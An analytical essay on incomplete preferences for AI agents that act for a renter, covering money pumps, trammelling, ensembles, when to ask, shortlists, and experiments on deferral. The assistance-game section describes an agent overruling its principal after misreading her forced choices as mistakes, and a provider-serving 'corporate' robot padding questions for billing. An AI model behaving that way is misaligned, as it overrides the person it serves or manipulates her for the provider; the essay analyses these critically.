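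A money pump run in the other direction can produce such gains. Suppose the agent holds A and knows that it can swap A for B and then B for A+. An agent that refuses every swap between unranked flats keeps A and misses the discount. Thornley's Caprice Rule, which he suggests in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, covers both directions. The agent compares whole sequences of trades, rules out any sequence that is worse than another, and picks arbitrarily from the rest. Since A+ is available, the agent must not end with A, but it may end with B.

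### Whether past options should matter

Gustafsson's main objection to these rules is that A+ is a sunk cost once the agent has given it up. Two agents might both hold flat B, one because it had B from the start and the other because it gave up A+ for it. Each is now offered flat A at the full rent. Thornley's policy lets the first agent accept but requires the second to refuse, although they have the same flat, offer and prospects.

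The second principal does not prefer A to B, so by her own standards she loses nothing when the agent refuses. If she did lose something, treating the two agents differently would be irrational. People who sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive make themselves worse off because of a sunk cost, whereas the agent uses the past only to settle a choice that the principal's preferences leave open.

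A delegate also has a reason to care about the whole sequence of choices, which a person choosing for herself may lack. The principal will judge the agent by the lease it signs and the alternatives it had. If she asks why she is paying 20 euros more for a flat the agent had already reserved, it is not a good answer to say that each swap was acceptable.

The objection is much stronger if she changes her mind between the swaps. Suppose that after the agent has taken B, she decides that only weights from 0.55 to 0.6 are acceptable. She now prefers A to B, by 6.2 to 5.8 even at 0.55. Thornley's policy still excludes A because she likes it less than A+. Keeping B would avoid a 20-euro loss but leave her worse off than A would, by the equivalent of at least 40 euros. The proof that the policy never conflicts with her preferences assumes that those preferences stay the same. An agent should therefore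 drop the policy's restriction when she expresses a new preference, and accept the 20-euro loss.

### Gains from committing in advance

In *Why Not Subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different argument for completing one's preferences. They consider a system that receives random offers, rather than a fixed series from a broker, and could commit beforehand to accepting some of them. In their example, two friends sharing a pizza both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If each can veto a change, they never swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. By agreeing in advance to give up one veto each, they can end up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

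The two friends can represent two weights that a single person accepts. If the renter's agent refuses any swap that is worse under either of her weights, 0.4 or 0.6, it will never swap A for B or B for A+. Suppose that half the time the agent holds A and is offered B, and the other half it holds B and is offered A+. It receives only one offer, and it has to choose a policy before it knows which offer will come.

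| Policy | Result if it holds A | Result if it holds B | Weights at which the policy is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | A | B | None |
| Accept only B for A | B | B | 0.4 to 0.475 |
| Accept both swaps | B | A+ | 0.475 to 0.5 |
| Accept only A+ for B | A | A+ | 0.5 to 0.6 |

If she accepts both swaps, she ends up with B half the time, just as she would if she refused both. The other half of the time, she gets A+ instead of A. Her average gain is 0.1 at every weight, although neither swap is an improvement on its own.

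The frequencies do not usually balance so neatly. If the agent holds A three quarters of the time, accepting both swaps raises the chance of B from a quarter to three quarters, which makes her worse off on average at a weight of 0.6. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the agent commit to swapping B for A+ every time but A for B with a probability of only one third. The chance of B then stays at a quarter, the chance of A falls from three quarters to a half, and the agent gets A+ the remaining quarter of the time.

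They claim that this works whenever someone prefers one option to another but ranks neither against a third, which is the pattern the small-improvement test detects. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, because a system that can make commitments has a reason to fill in the missing rankings. They present the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous. Among other things, it assumes that both sides have the same beliefs about which offers will come, and that every relevant offer has some chance of coming.

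Thornley replies that the gain comes from replacing a bad rule. An agent with a veto at every weight is short-sighted, and an agent that can foresee the offers can use the Caprice Rule to avoid the loss while keeping its preferences incomplete. An agent that cannot foresee the offers never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change. A designer with more foresight could still complete the agent's preferences, but this does not always help. Suppose the agent must take flat A or flat B. Half the time, taking B leads to an offer of A+, and the other half, taking A leads to an offer of B+. Whichever flat the designer tells it to take, the agent misses the better version half the time.

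Wentworth answers that an agent can care about the future and still not know which trades it will be able to make, so the difficulty is not short-sightedness. Wentworth also argues that small decision trees with known offers are a poor model of most environments. Thornley responds that the agent can assign probabilities to the offers and plan accordingly.

As the table shows, an agent that compares policies in advance rejects "refuse both swaps", because accepting both is better at every weight. It may choose any of the other three policies. The agent therefore does not have to complete the principal's preferences in one particular way to get the gain, but whichever policy it picks would be best at some fixed weight.

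### Whether a history-sensitive rule is a hidden ranking

The most serious objection to the rules that avoid money pumps is that following them may gradually complete an agent's preferences. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents* suggested that this happens under the Caprice Rule, because each choice between unranked options restricts later ones. Thornley accepts that choices can have this effect, but says that the preferences become complete only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen.

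Petersen calls the worry trammelling and distinguishes what an agent may choose, what it must choose and what it does choose. Suppose a mule cannot rank hay against water and sets off towards the hay. You can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred hay, because it could just as well have gone to the water. Similarly, an agent may behave predictably once it has settled on a plan, even though several plans were open to it at the start.

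Surprises are harder to handle because the agent could not plan for them. Petersen proves that if an unexpected extension of the problem adds no new options, the agent's choice remains as open as before. If it does add new options, the rule can require the agent to pick one of two options that it does not rank, but Petersen also proves a limit on how often this can happen. The limit assumes that options fall into separate groups, with every pair comparable inside a group and none comparable across groups. The flats do not fit this assumption, because a flat scoring (9, 5) is comparable with both A and B, which are not comparable with each other. A weaker result still applies to the flats. If the principal ranks none of the available flats against another, and no other flat beats any of them, the rule leaves the choice open.

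Wentworth replied that, for his purposes, it doesn't matter whether the agent had to make a choice or merely made it. On his reading, the agent picks one of several complete rankings at the start and then behaves as though it had always held that ranking, so all the trammelling happens at once, before the first choice. Petersen answered that it is not so easy to infer a ranking from behaviour, because an agent that takes B when A, A+ and B are all available may take A+ the next time.

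The flats example suggests that both are partly right. Suppose the agent gives up A+ for B and then refuses A. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.45 would make the same choices, since that weight scores B at 6.2, A+ at 6.0 and A at 5.8. But if the broker offers A+ again, the agent with the fixed weight must refuse, while an agent that remembers what it turned down may accept. The second agent can even switch back and forth between A+ and B, losing only time.

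So a history-sensitive rule does not have to impose a complete ranking, though it may look like one over a short series of choices. How long the restriction lasts matters to the principal. If the agent refuses A for the rest of this week's search because it gave up A+, the principal loses nothing. If it still avoids central flats two years later because of that refusal, it has turned an arbitrary pick into a standing preference for space. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on Thornley's and Petersen's work, suggest that designers can build tool-like AI systems whose preferences are locally coherent without fitting a single utility function. A rule that keeps the agent consistent within one search and then lapses would be one way to do this.

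### What a delegate has to remember

An agent can refuse options worse than one it turned down only if it remembers what it turned down. A person searching for a flat will probably remember giving up the same flat at a lower rent yesterday. An AI agent starting a new session may have no record of such a decision unless it was stored. The same problem arises when sub-agents, which are separate copies or programs, handle different parts of a task. One sub-agent may trade A+ for B, and another, which has only the information that the principal has B, may then trade B for A. Neither trade goes against the principal's preferences, and the sub-agents need a shared record to avoid this outcome, since better judgement would not help.

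The record can be short. For each option the agent could have had and gave up, it should contain the terms, the date and the range of weights the principal accepted at the time. The agent can leave out any declined option that the principal likes less than another one in the record, since anything worse than the omitted option is also worse than the recorded one. If A+ is in the record, A does not need an entry. The record should also leave out flats that somebody else rented before the agent could reserve them, because the agent never gave them up.

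Without a record, the principal can lose much more than 20 euros. The principal does not rank A and B unless rent changes favour one flat over the other by more than about 80 euros. A broker who controls both flats can therefore raise both rents together. The agent starts with A+, and the broker offers B at its advertised rent, then A at 20 euros above its advertised rent, then B at 40 above, and so on. Each swap is between unranked flats. After ten swaps, the principal is back in flat A and pays 200 euros a month more than at the start, and the broker can continue.

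Nothing forces the agent to accept these offers, but that does little to protect an agent that decides each one by tossing a coin and then forgets the result. A broker who knows this can repeat a refused offer until the agent accepts, which takes two attempts on average. Gustafsson's remark that non-forcing pumps are poor schemes for making money applies to a single pass, in which the agent's refusal is final.

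Two other policies stop this pump without a record. An agent that follows Bewley's inertia rule keeps A+ because B is not better at every accepted weight, but it also misses the chance to go from A to A+ by way of B. An agent that uses one fixed weight never ends up with a worse version of a flat it could have kept, as long as it knows which offers are coming or treats each offer as final. Sub-agents can coordinate by sharing that weight.

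A fixed weight is a problem because it ranks flats that the principal left unranked, without asking her. At 0.45 the agent takes B over A in every search, and after several moves she may have lived outside the centre for ten years because of a number that somebody chose to prevent money pumps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a related criticism of the data that developers use to align AI systems. People who compare two outputs usually have to say which is better and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. According to the paper, these forced answers can make a fully rational person look only boundedly rational.

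An agent could reduce this problem by drawing a new weight from the renter's accepted range for each search and using it until she signs a lease. This keeps its choices consistent within a search and avoids favouring the same kind of flat every time. It gives up some of the gain that Wentworth and Lorell describe, because a commitment covering all her searches could do better on average at every weight. Whichever policy the agent uses, it should store her range separately from the weight it applied and mark each choice that the policy decided, so that she can see which flats reflect her preferences and which reflect a rule for avoiding losses.

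## Formal models of when to ask and which options to show

An agent can mark a choice as left open by the principal's preferences only if it notices, when it chooses, that those preferences don't settle the choice. Wang argues that no current AI agent can notice this, because of how designers build agents that pursue several objectives, and calls this the Identification Problem.

### Why optimisers miss incommensurable options

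Most such agents use fixed weights, as the planning software in a self-driving car does, so they can find only a best flat or an exact tie. Others compute a Pareto front, the set of flats for which no other flat is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Because the front depends only on the flats' scores, it contains both A and B whether the principal has an exact weight of 0.45, is indifferent or accepts every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent therefore cannot infer from the front which of these preferences the principal has.

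Engineers usually treat the front as an intermediate step. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers in the United States. The policies trade off total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. The researchers discarded the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. But once policymakers choose one, the algorithm ranks the candidates for each liver by a single number, so it can't leave any of them unranked.

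An agent's policy entropy is not a reliable sign of incommensurability either. Policy entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over its possible actions, so it is higher at 50/50 than at 10/90. Wang points out that an even split can also result from ignorance or from equally good options.

Developers could also train a language model on choices that people have labelled as incommensurable. Wang thinks this could work in theory but doubts that most people can tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty without training in the concepts. A questionnaire could partly avoid this difficulty by asking whether taking 20 euros off one option would decide the choice, which needs no special vocabulary. But people who are unsure what they prefer would still give the same answers as people who have no preference.

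Wang adds that the problem would remain even if moral experts agreed on everything. If they agreed, with certainty, on which values an agent should serve and that no exact weights are correct, they would also agree that certain choices are hard, but an agent with a fixed formula would treat them all as easy.

### Several weights that must agree

Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of models that evaluate the same options. Engineers normally combine the models' outputs by a vote, but Wang requires unanimity. Each model uses one of the weights that are permissible for the principal, an idea Wang takes from Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of permissible orderings. If every model ranks the same option first, the agent treats that option as preferred. If every model ranks the options equally, the agent treats the principal as indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, the agent flags the choice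 as hard.

Here are the results for three models with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on location.

| Comparison | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5.6 to 6.4 | 6.0 to 6.0 | 6.4 to 5.6 | Disagreement |
| A+ against A | 5.8 to 5.6 | 6.2 to 6.0 | 6.6 to 6.4 | A+ |
| A+ against B | 5.8 to 6.4 | 6.2 to 6.0 | 6.6 to 5.6 | Disagreement |
| (9, 5) against B | 6.6 to 6.4 | 7.0 to 6.0 | 7.4 to 5.6 | (9, 5) |

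The 20-euro discount changes the result only at the middle weight, so the models still rank A+ and B differently, as the small-improvement test requires. They all rank the (9, 5) flat above B, which an agent could not learn from the Pareto front.

This method works only if the designer chooses the right weights. If the designer uses only 0.48 and 0.52, both models score A+ above B and the agent misses a hard choice. If the designer adds a model with a weight of 0.3, it scores the (9, 5) flat at 6.2 and B at 6.8, and the agent flags a choice that the principal finds easy. An ensemble with several weights also can't represent indifference between flats with different scores. If the principal's exact weight is 0.5, she is indifferent between A and B, but the ensemble will wrongly treat them as incommensurable.

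The agent can get the weights from the principal by asking how much cheaper A's rent would have to be for her to prefer A to B, and how much cheaper B's would have to be for her to prefer B to A. If she answers 80 euros both times, her range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Someone with an exact weight of 0.45 already prefers B and switches to A when A is 40 euros cheaper, so there is no range of discounts over which they prefer neither. People may not answer such questions very accurately, but even rough answers are better than a range the designer guessed.

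Wang explores the ensemble as a concept and does not test whether it is technically feasible. It would probably be slower and more expensive than a single model, which matters more for driving a car than for searching for a flat.

### Checking whether better measurement would settle it

The models in an ordinary ensemble disagree because they were trained on too little data. When its models disagree, an agent therefore needs to determine whether more information would resolve the disagreement. Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose asking, "Would better measurement collapse this conflict?" The system reruns the comparison with better evidence and again with narrower ranges of uncertainty. It also tests whether its scores track the values they stand for. If the conflict disappears, engineers should fix the measurement. If it persists, the system needs an explicit rule for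 handling it. When the system can't tell which kind of conflict it has found, it assumes that the conflict is real.

Suppose the agent scored location by distance to the centre, but the renter works in a suburb. If the agent rescores location by her commute, A's location score drops from 8 to 6 and B is better at every weight she accepts, so the conflict came from a bad measurement. If A still scores 8, the conflict remains.

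The diagnostic is more reliable for facts about the flats than for facts about the principal, because she may have an exact weight that none of the agent's measurements can reveal. A persistent conflict is therefore only weak evidence that her values leave the flats unranked.

Hughes and Nguyen also suggest treating options as incommensurable when a small change in the weights changes which option comes first. They recommend that the system then drop any option that breaks a hard constraint or falls below a minimum on some value, tell the user that the values don't settle the choice, and offer a limited set of options or pass the decision on. This is sensible advice for hard choices, but the test is too broad because it can also treat options as incommensurable when the principal prefers one of them. For example, a principal with an exact weight of 0.49 prefers B by 6.04 to 5.96, but moving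 the weight by 0.02 reverses the order. The agent should therefore vary the weight only within the range she accepts.

So far there is no evidence of how often the diagnostic gives the right answer. Hughes and Nguyen's toy benchmark, which has five types of case, tests only whether a system follows their procedure. They leave the comparison with people's own judgements to future work.

### Act, ask or do nothing

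In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a simple game about when a machine should ask. A robot is designed to satisfy a person's preferences but has incomplete information about them. It can carry out an action, do nothing, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person approve it or switch the robot off. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

Suppose the agent has reserved flat B for the renter and could swap it for A. She has an exact weight, and as far as the agent knows, it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

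- If the agent swaps, the average total is 6.0.
- If it does nothing, the average total is also 6.0.
- If it asks, she takes A when her weight is above 0.5 and keeps B when it is below. In both cases the flat she gets is worth 6.2 on average.

Asking is therefore worth 0.2, or 20 euros a month at the rate used for A's discount. The agent should ask if answering would bother her less than losing that amount. If the agent could swap B for A+, it would get 6.2 on average by swapping without asking and about 6.31 by asking, so asking would be worth only about 11 euros a month. If A were 80 euros cheaper, asking would be worth nothing, because she would not refuse the swap at any weight in the range.

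In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon extend the game. Their robot learns the person's utility function from a record of her choices. They first assume that she has only one utility function and that the robot loses nothing by asking questions, and they distinguish four cases.

| | The robot is certain of her utility | The robot is uncertain |
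|---|---|---|
| She makes no mistakes | Asking is as good as the best alternative | Asking is always optimal |
| She makes mistakes | Asking is never optimal | It depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often she errs |

A robot that is certain of the right choice does not ask a person who makes mistakes, because her answer could only replace that choice with a wrong one. An uncertain robot has to weigh her mistakes against its own. For example, if she is equally likely to answer wrongly at every weight, the agent should ask about A+ and B only if she errs less than about 26% of the time.

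Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot received 30 error-prone comparisons from a simulated person. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Three other versions tracked their uncertainty in different ways, and all sometimes deferred. A flat-hunting agent with a fixed weight of 0.55 resembles the robot that never deferred, because it has no uncertainty that asking could resolve.

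In one model, a robot that is penalised even slightly for asking questions doesn't ask them, even when the person never makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who values her supervisory role should not penalise messages. That seems too strong for a principal who has delegated a task to save time. If the agent keeps track of its uncertainty, she can put a price on being asked and still be asked the important questions. At a price of 15 euros a month, the agent would ask about A and B but not about A+ and B.

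The agent's provider may prefer that the agent ask more questions. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot that always proposes whatever the person is most likely to approve, and call this strategy "corporate". It produces many messages, which suits a company that charges by use. If the robot knows the person's preferences and she makes no mistakes, she will approve even the smallest improvement. Such an agent could offer the renter the same flat at 5 euros off and then at 10 euros off, even if 20 euros off was available from the start.

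### Why forced answers look like mistakes

Now suppose the renter is perfectly rational but has two utility functions, one for location and one for space, and no fixed exchange rate between them. What happens if somebody makes her choose anyway? Benavoli and colleagues assume that she uses a slightly different weight each time. The weights follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution around her usual weight, with standard deviation τ. Her probability of choosing x over y is then approximately

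Φ( (v(x) − v(y)) / (τ · |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ).

Here v is the total at her usual weight, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's leads over y on location and space, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. For example, if her usual weight is 0.5 and τ is 0.05, about 95% of her weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

- **A against B:** the totals are equal, so she chooses A half the time.
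- **A+ against B:** A+ leads by 0.2 overall, by 4.2 on location and by −3.8 on space. The ratio is 0.2 / (0.05 × 8) = 0.5, and she chooses A+ about 69% of the time.
- **A+ against A:** A+ leads by 0.2 on both. The weight makes no difference, and she always chooses A+.

Her choices look erratic only where there is a trade-off. But an agent that assumes she has a single utility function will conclude from the 69% that she slightly prefers A+ and often makes mistakes. If it is also certain of that function, it will stop asking her. Suppose it has reserved B. It calculates that swapping to A+ gives her 6.2, while asking gives her only about 6.14, because she would "mistakenly" keep B 31% of the time. Forcing her to choose can therefore lead the agent to overrule her when she had no preference between the options.

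### Letting her answer "neither"

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person answer that neither option is better. The robot then keeps a separate score for each utility function and counts one move as better than another only if no score is lower and at least one is higher. They tested whether a robot can learn from such answers by simulating a person with two utility functions, who returned both options when each was best on one of them. From 100 choices among 60 options, the robot learned how each function ordered the options, but it could not learn the size of the differences.

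They then state that deferring is never dominated if she is rational, whether or not the robot is certain of her utilities. This assumes that she follows Bewley's inertia rule and keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. For a tenant whose lease is ending, the result depends on which flat the agent happened to reserve first.

The result seems to fail when the agent is uncertain. Suppose the renter lives in flat C, which scores (5.8, 5.8), and the agent finds a new flat that by her standards is equally likely to score (8, 4) or (4, 8). If the agent asks, she does not rank the new flat against C and stays there. If it moves her without asking, she gets (6, 6) on average, which is better on both scores. Acting therefore dominates asking, although she is perfectly rational.

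The proof applies Jensen's inequality to each utility function separately. That would be valid if she received the higher of the two scores on each function, but she cannot combine one flat's location with the other's space. The problem remains under the bell-shaped uncertainty that Benavoli and colleagues use. Suppose the new flat's leads on location and space are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Moving her gains an average of 1 on each score, while asking gains only about 0.91.

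Asking does provide a weaker guarantee, which is that she never ends up with a flat she ranks below the one the agent would have chosen, whatever her utilities turn out to be. Philosophers disagreed over the two sealed offers about whether such a guarantee matters more than a better average. Here, a prospectist would have the agent move her, and a deferentialist would allow it to ask.

The model also leaves open what the agent should do when no move dominates. Suppose the agent knows both of her utility functions exactly, has reserved B and could swap it for A. Swapping gives (8, 4), while asking and doing nothing both give (4, 8). Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot then remains undecided and takes no action. If there is a deadline, taking no action means renting B.

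### What asking is worth without a true weight

The 20-euro value of asking depended on one weight being correct. If the principal accepts the whole range, no weight has a probability of being correct, and the average of 6.2 no longer measures anything. Suppose the agent would rent A without asking, but she picks B when asked. B is ahead of A by 0.8 at a weight of 0.4 and behind by 0.8 at 0.6, so her values do not determine whether the question made her better or worse off. Recording the gain as zero would wrongly treat her as indifferent.

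In the model, asking is sometimes worse than not asking. Suppose the agent would toss a fair coin between A and B if it didn't ask, and the user would pick at random if it did. Either way she has an even chance of getting A or B, so asking only takes up her time.

The reason to ask must therefore come from something the model leaves out. She may form a preference once she thinks about the two flats, as Wang and Chang both believe people can. She may also want to decide for herself where she lives, even if she decides by picking.

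Another reason to ask is that the agent may be wrong about her. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that she has an exact weight, spread evenly over the range, the measurable part of the gain is a quarter of 0.2, or 5 euros a month. Over a one-year lease that is 60 euros, which is probably worth a short message. Asking may not be worthwhile for an internet contract, where much less is at stake. If she has already said that she has thought about it and has no preference, the chance of an exact weight is lower, so the agent has less reason to ask again.

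### Which flats to show

The safest choice set contains every flat that is best at some accepted weight, so it includes the best flat whichever of those weights the principal settles on. But in a big city, the set could be large and full of near-duplicates. Suppose the agent has A+, B and a new flat E, which is slightly more central and slightly smaller than A+.

| Flat | Scores | Average total | Best at weights |
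|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | (8.2, 4.2) | 6.20 | 0.475 to 0.556 |
| B | (4, 8) | 6.00 | 0.4 to 0.475 |
| E | (8.6, 3.7) | 6.15 | 0.556 to 0.6 |

If the agent shows only two flats, the obvious pair is A+ and E, which have the highest averages. But she will probably like both or neither. A better measure is the expected utility of selection, which *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) defines as the expected utility of the set's most preferred element. With an exact weight that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the pairs compare as follows:

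- A+ and E: 6.20
- B and E: 6.30
- A+ and B: 6.31

The agent should show A+ and B, although E is better than B on average.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under very general assumptions, the set of options with the highest expected utility of selection is also the most informative set to ask the principal to choose from. The agent therefore does not need to worsen the shortlist to learn more about her, for example by adding contrasting flats she is unlikely to rent.

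The pair B and E shows why. If she picks E, the agent learns that her weight is above about 0.48. A+ then has a higher average than E, 6.37 to 6.35, so the agent would recommend A+. It would have done better to show A+ instead of E. Replacing each flat on the list with the one the agent would recommend if she picked it never makes the list worse, and here it produces the list A+ and B.

The result applies to an agent that looks only one question ahead, which is what "myopically" means in the title. An agent planning a series of questions might do better with a different first question.

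Finding the best set among hundreds of flats can take a lot of computation. A faster, greedy method starts with the single best flat and repeatedly adds whichever flat improves the set most. Here it picks A+ first and then B. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* cites a guarantee that, under some models of how people answer, this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The guarantee is weak for these flats, because 63% of 6.31 is 3.99 and each of the three flats alone is worth more than that.

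Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, proved a similar result for agents that have a range of possible weights but no probabilities for them. A list's maximum regret is the most by which the best flat on the market can beat the best flat on the list, at any weight in the range. The maximum regret is 0.04 for A+ and B, 0.07 for B and E, and 0.60 for A+ and E, so the agent again shows A+ and B.

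Both results assume that the principal has a "true" utility function that determines her choices. Viappiani and Boutilier call this assumption a methodological convenience and acknowledge that people often construct their preferences while deciding. They also contrast their approach with models in which options can be inherently incomparable.

The regret figures are useful even if there is no true weight. At every weight the principal accepts, the pair A+ and B includes a flat within 0.04 of the best one on the market. That is a reasonable standard for a short list, although it assumes, as maximin does, that points at different weights are comparable. Adding E would remove the remaining gap, which is worth at most 4 euros a month. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a third flat would put her off choosing.

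What the agent learns from her answer does depend on whether she has a true weight. If she takes B, Viappiani and Boutilier's agent concludes that her weight is below 0.475 and may favour spacious flats in later searches. But if she had no preference and simply picked B, she still accepts every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent should then rent B for her and leave the range unchanged, unless she says she would choose the same way again.

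## Experiments on whether people's preferences are incomplete

Danan (2005) points out in *Dissertation Abstract* that forced choices in experiments don't show whether people's preferences are complete, because people with and without complete preferences can make the same choices. Similarly, a signed lease doesn't show whether the renter preferred flat B or simply picked it. Experimenters therefore have to let people avoid choosing, for example by paying to decide later, leaving the choice to a coin or answering "I don't know". However, people who do have a preference may also avoid choosing in these ways.

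### Paying to decide later

Danan assumes that a person is unable to rank two options if and only if she would rather postpone the choice than commit to either option now. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used this assumption to test whether people's preferences are complete. Participants chose between a sure sum and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. They could choose in the first session and earn a small bonus, or wait until a second session. An indifferent person would take the bonus, because she has nothing to gain by waiting. Enough people waited for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete", and the effect was about as large for riskier lotteries as for safer ones.

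But waiting also appeals to someone who expects to know more later. Suppose the renter has an exact weight on location, either 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability, and expects to work out which by next week. Either flat is worth 6.0 to her on average if she chooses now, but if she waits she gets the better one, which is worth 6.2. She would pay up to 20 euros a month for the delay even though her preferences are complete. A renter who accepts every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and doesn't expect to change her mind, has no such reason to pay. The test can therefore wrongly classify the first renter's preferences as incomplete and fail to detect that the second renter's are.

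Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, had one group choose among headsets and let another group pay a small amount to put off the choice until the end of the experiment. About 35% of subjects deferred. The group that could defer chose more consistently, as we would expect if some of the forced choices did not reflect a preference. Most of those who deferred departed from the standard model because they sometimes hesitated, not because the choices they did make contradicted each other. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences described most of them better than the standard model did.

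The difference in consistency between the groups shrank during the experiment, and some evidence suggests that people in the forced group learned what they liked just by thinking about it. At least some of the gaps in preferences may therefore have existed because people had not yet thought about headsets.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave 55 people in Maastricht a list of 21 choices between two urns. Each urn held 100 red and black balls, and a subject was paid 15 euros if the ball drawn was the colour they had chosen. The mix in the first urn was known and changed by five balls from one row to the next, so that the chance of winning went from 100% down to 0%. Nobody in the room knew the mix in the second urn. In every row, people could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case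 a fair random device would choose for them.

This list works as a small-improvement test, because each row changes the known chance by five percentage points. Under most standard theories, people should therefore use the random device at most once. Cettolin and Riedl excluded people who had turned down an obviously better option at either end of the list. Of the 35 people who remained, 48% used the device at least twice, mostly in neighbouring rows.

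They then gave the same list to 50 new people, but replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of 7.50 euros. Of those who passed the same check, 90% used the device at most once, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the first result. In a third experiment, they raised the unknown urn's prize to 20 euros. People used the device at higher winning chances in the first urn than before, as expected if they had a range of estimates for the unknown urn.

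The comparison with the sure payment also limits how far the result applies to the renter. People had trouble ranking the urns mainly when they lacked a fact that opening the second urn would have supplied. This is like not knowing whether flat A has noisy neighbours, rather than knowing everything about both flats and still not ranking them.

People may also use a random device because they like the gamble it creates. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same questions three times in a row, after telling them the questions would be repeated. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reports that 70% of those subjects gave different answers to the same question. This was more common for comparisons that seemed hard. Someone who knows that a question will be repeated and deliberately answers A, B, A may have a definite preference for a mixture, though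 Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often take such changes as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to tell the two motives apart by measuring how much people would pay to have the device choose. Someone who likes randomising should be willing to pay for it, but someone who just can't rank the urns need not be. Of the people whose choices had violated the standard theories, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked randomising. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. If these proportions also hold for the first experiment, only about a quarter of all its participants clearly had incomplete preferences, rather than half.

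### Separating hedging from a missing preference

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) use a stricter test. In each of 12 rounds, 218 people saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger or mix the two bets. Mixing appeals to a cautious person because a fair coin toss between the bets wins half the time, whichever shape is larger.

For each bet, subjects also said which known chance of winning would be just as good, and they could give a range, such as 45% to 55%. The experimenters then drew a chance at random. If it was above the range, the subject got that chance of winning. If it was below the range, she got her bet on the shape. If it was inside the range, a coin flip determined which of the two she got.

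Suppose someone gives the range 45% to 55% for both bets. Here is a simplified version of the argument that a liking for hedging could not explain this. It treats each drawn chance as a separate choice.

1. At a drawn chance of 54%, she accepts a coin toss between that chance and the bet on the left shape. So she likes this toss at least as much as the 54% chance itself.
2. The same is true of a toss between the 54% chance and the bet on the right shape.
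3. If she has complete preferences and likes hedging, she should like an even mixture of the two tosses at least as much as 54%.
4. In this mixture, she gets the 54% chance half the time and each bet a quarter of the time. Exactly one bet wins, so her total chance is 27% + 25% = 52%.
5. She would therefore have to like a 52% chance at least as much as a 54% chance of the same prize.

The actual tests rest on weaker assumptions and also use people's choices between the two bets. People mixed the bets in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of those rounds and hedging another 38%. Halevy and colleagues attribute the remaining 30% to incomplete preferences. They consider this a lower bound, since someone with incomplete preferences may happen to answer like someone with complete ones.

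Two of the rounds are especially relevant to options with several attributes. One showed a pair of squares and the other a pair of rectangles, with nearly the same difference in area. People found the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But half of them treated the squares as an even bet, while only 18% did so for the rectangles and 54% gave at least one range. Having to combine height and width seems to have left people unable to say how likely each shape was to be the larger, when they would otherwise have called the two equally likely. A renter who has to combine location and space may have similar trouble.

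Even so, one of the shapes was always larger, and everyone preferred winning to losing, so measuring the shapes would have shown which bet was better in every round. The experiment shows that people can fail to rank two bets without being indifferent or wanting to hedge. The renter's choice is different, because measuring the flats would not settle how much the renter should care about location.

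### Letting people withhold a comparison

Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people to compare gambles whose payoff depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid 11 dollars for a verb and 9 otherwise, and another paid 2 for a verb and 14 otherwise. People could say they preferred one gamble, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them.

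Nielsen and Rigotti paid people through a scheme that resembles delegation. They told people that an algorithm would learn from their answers and then choose a gamble for them in a question they would never see. The algorithm would ignore any comparison they said they could not make. Over two sets of 25 comparisons, 39% of people gave that answer at least once, but it made up only about 3% of all answers and about 7% of the answers from people who ever gave it.

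People seem to have understood the difference between "exactly the same" and "don't know". When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". They also tended to answer "don't know" when the gambles were further apart. When they compared other gambles with one paying 2 or 14 dollars, the average distance was 9.2 for those they answered "don't know" about and 6.0 for those they ranked as equal. This fits the example of the two flats, which differ a lot on both criteria.

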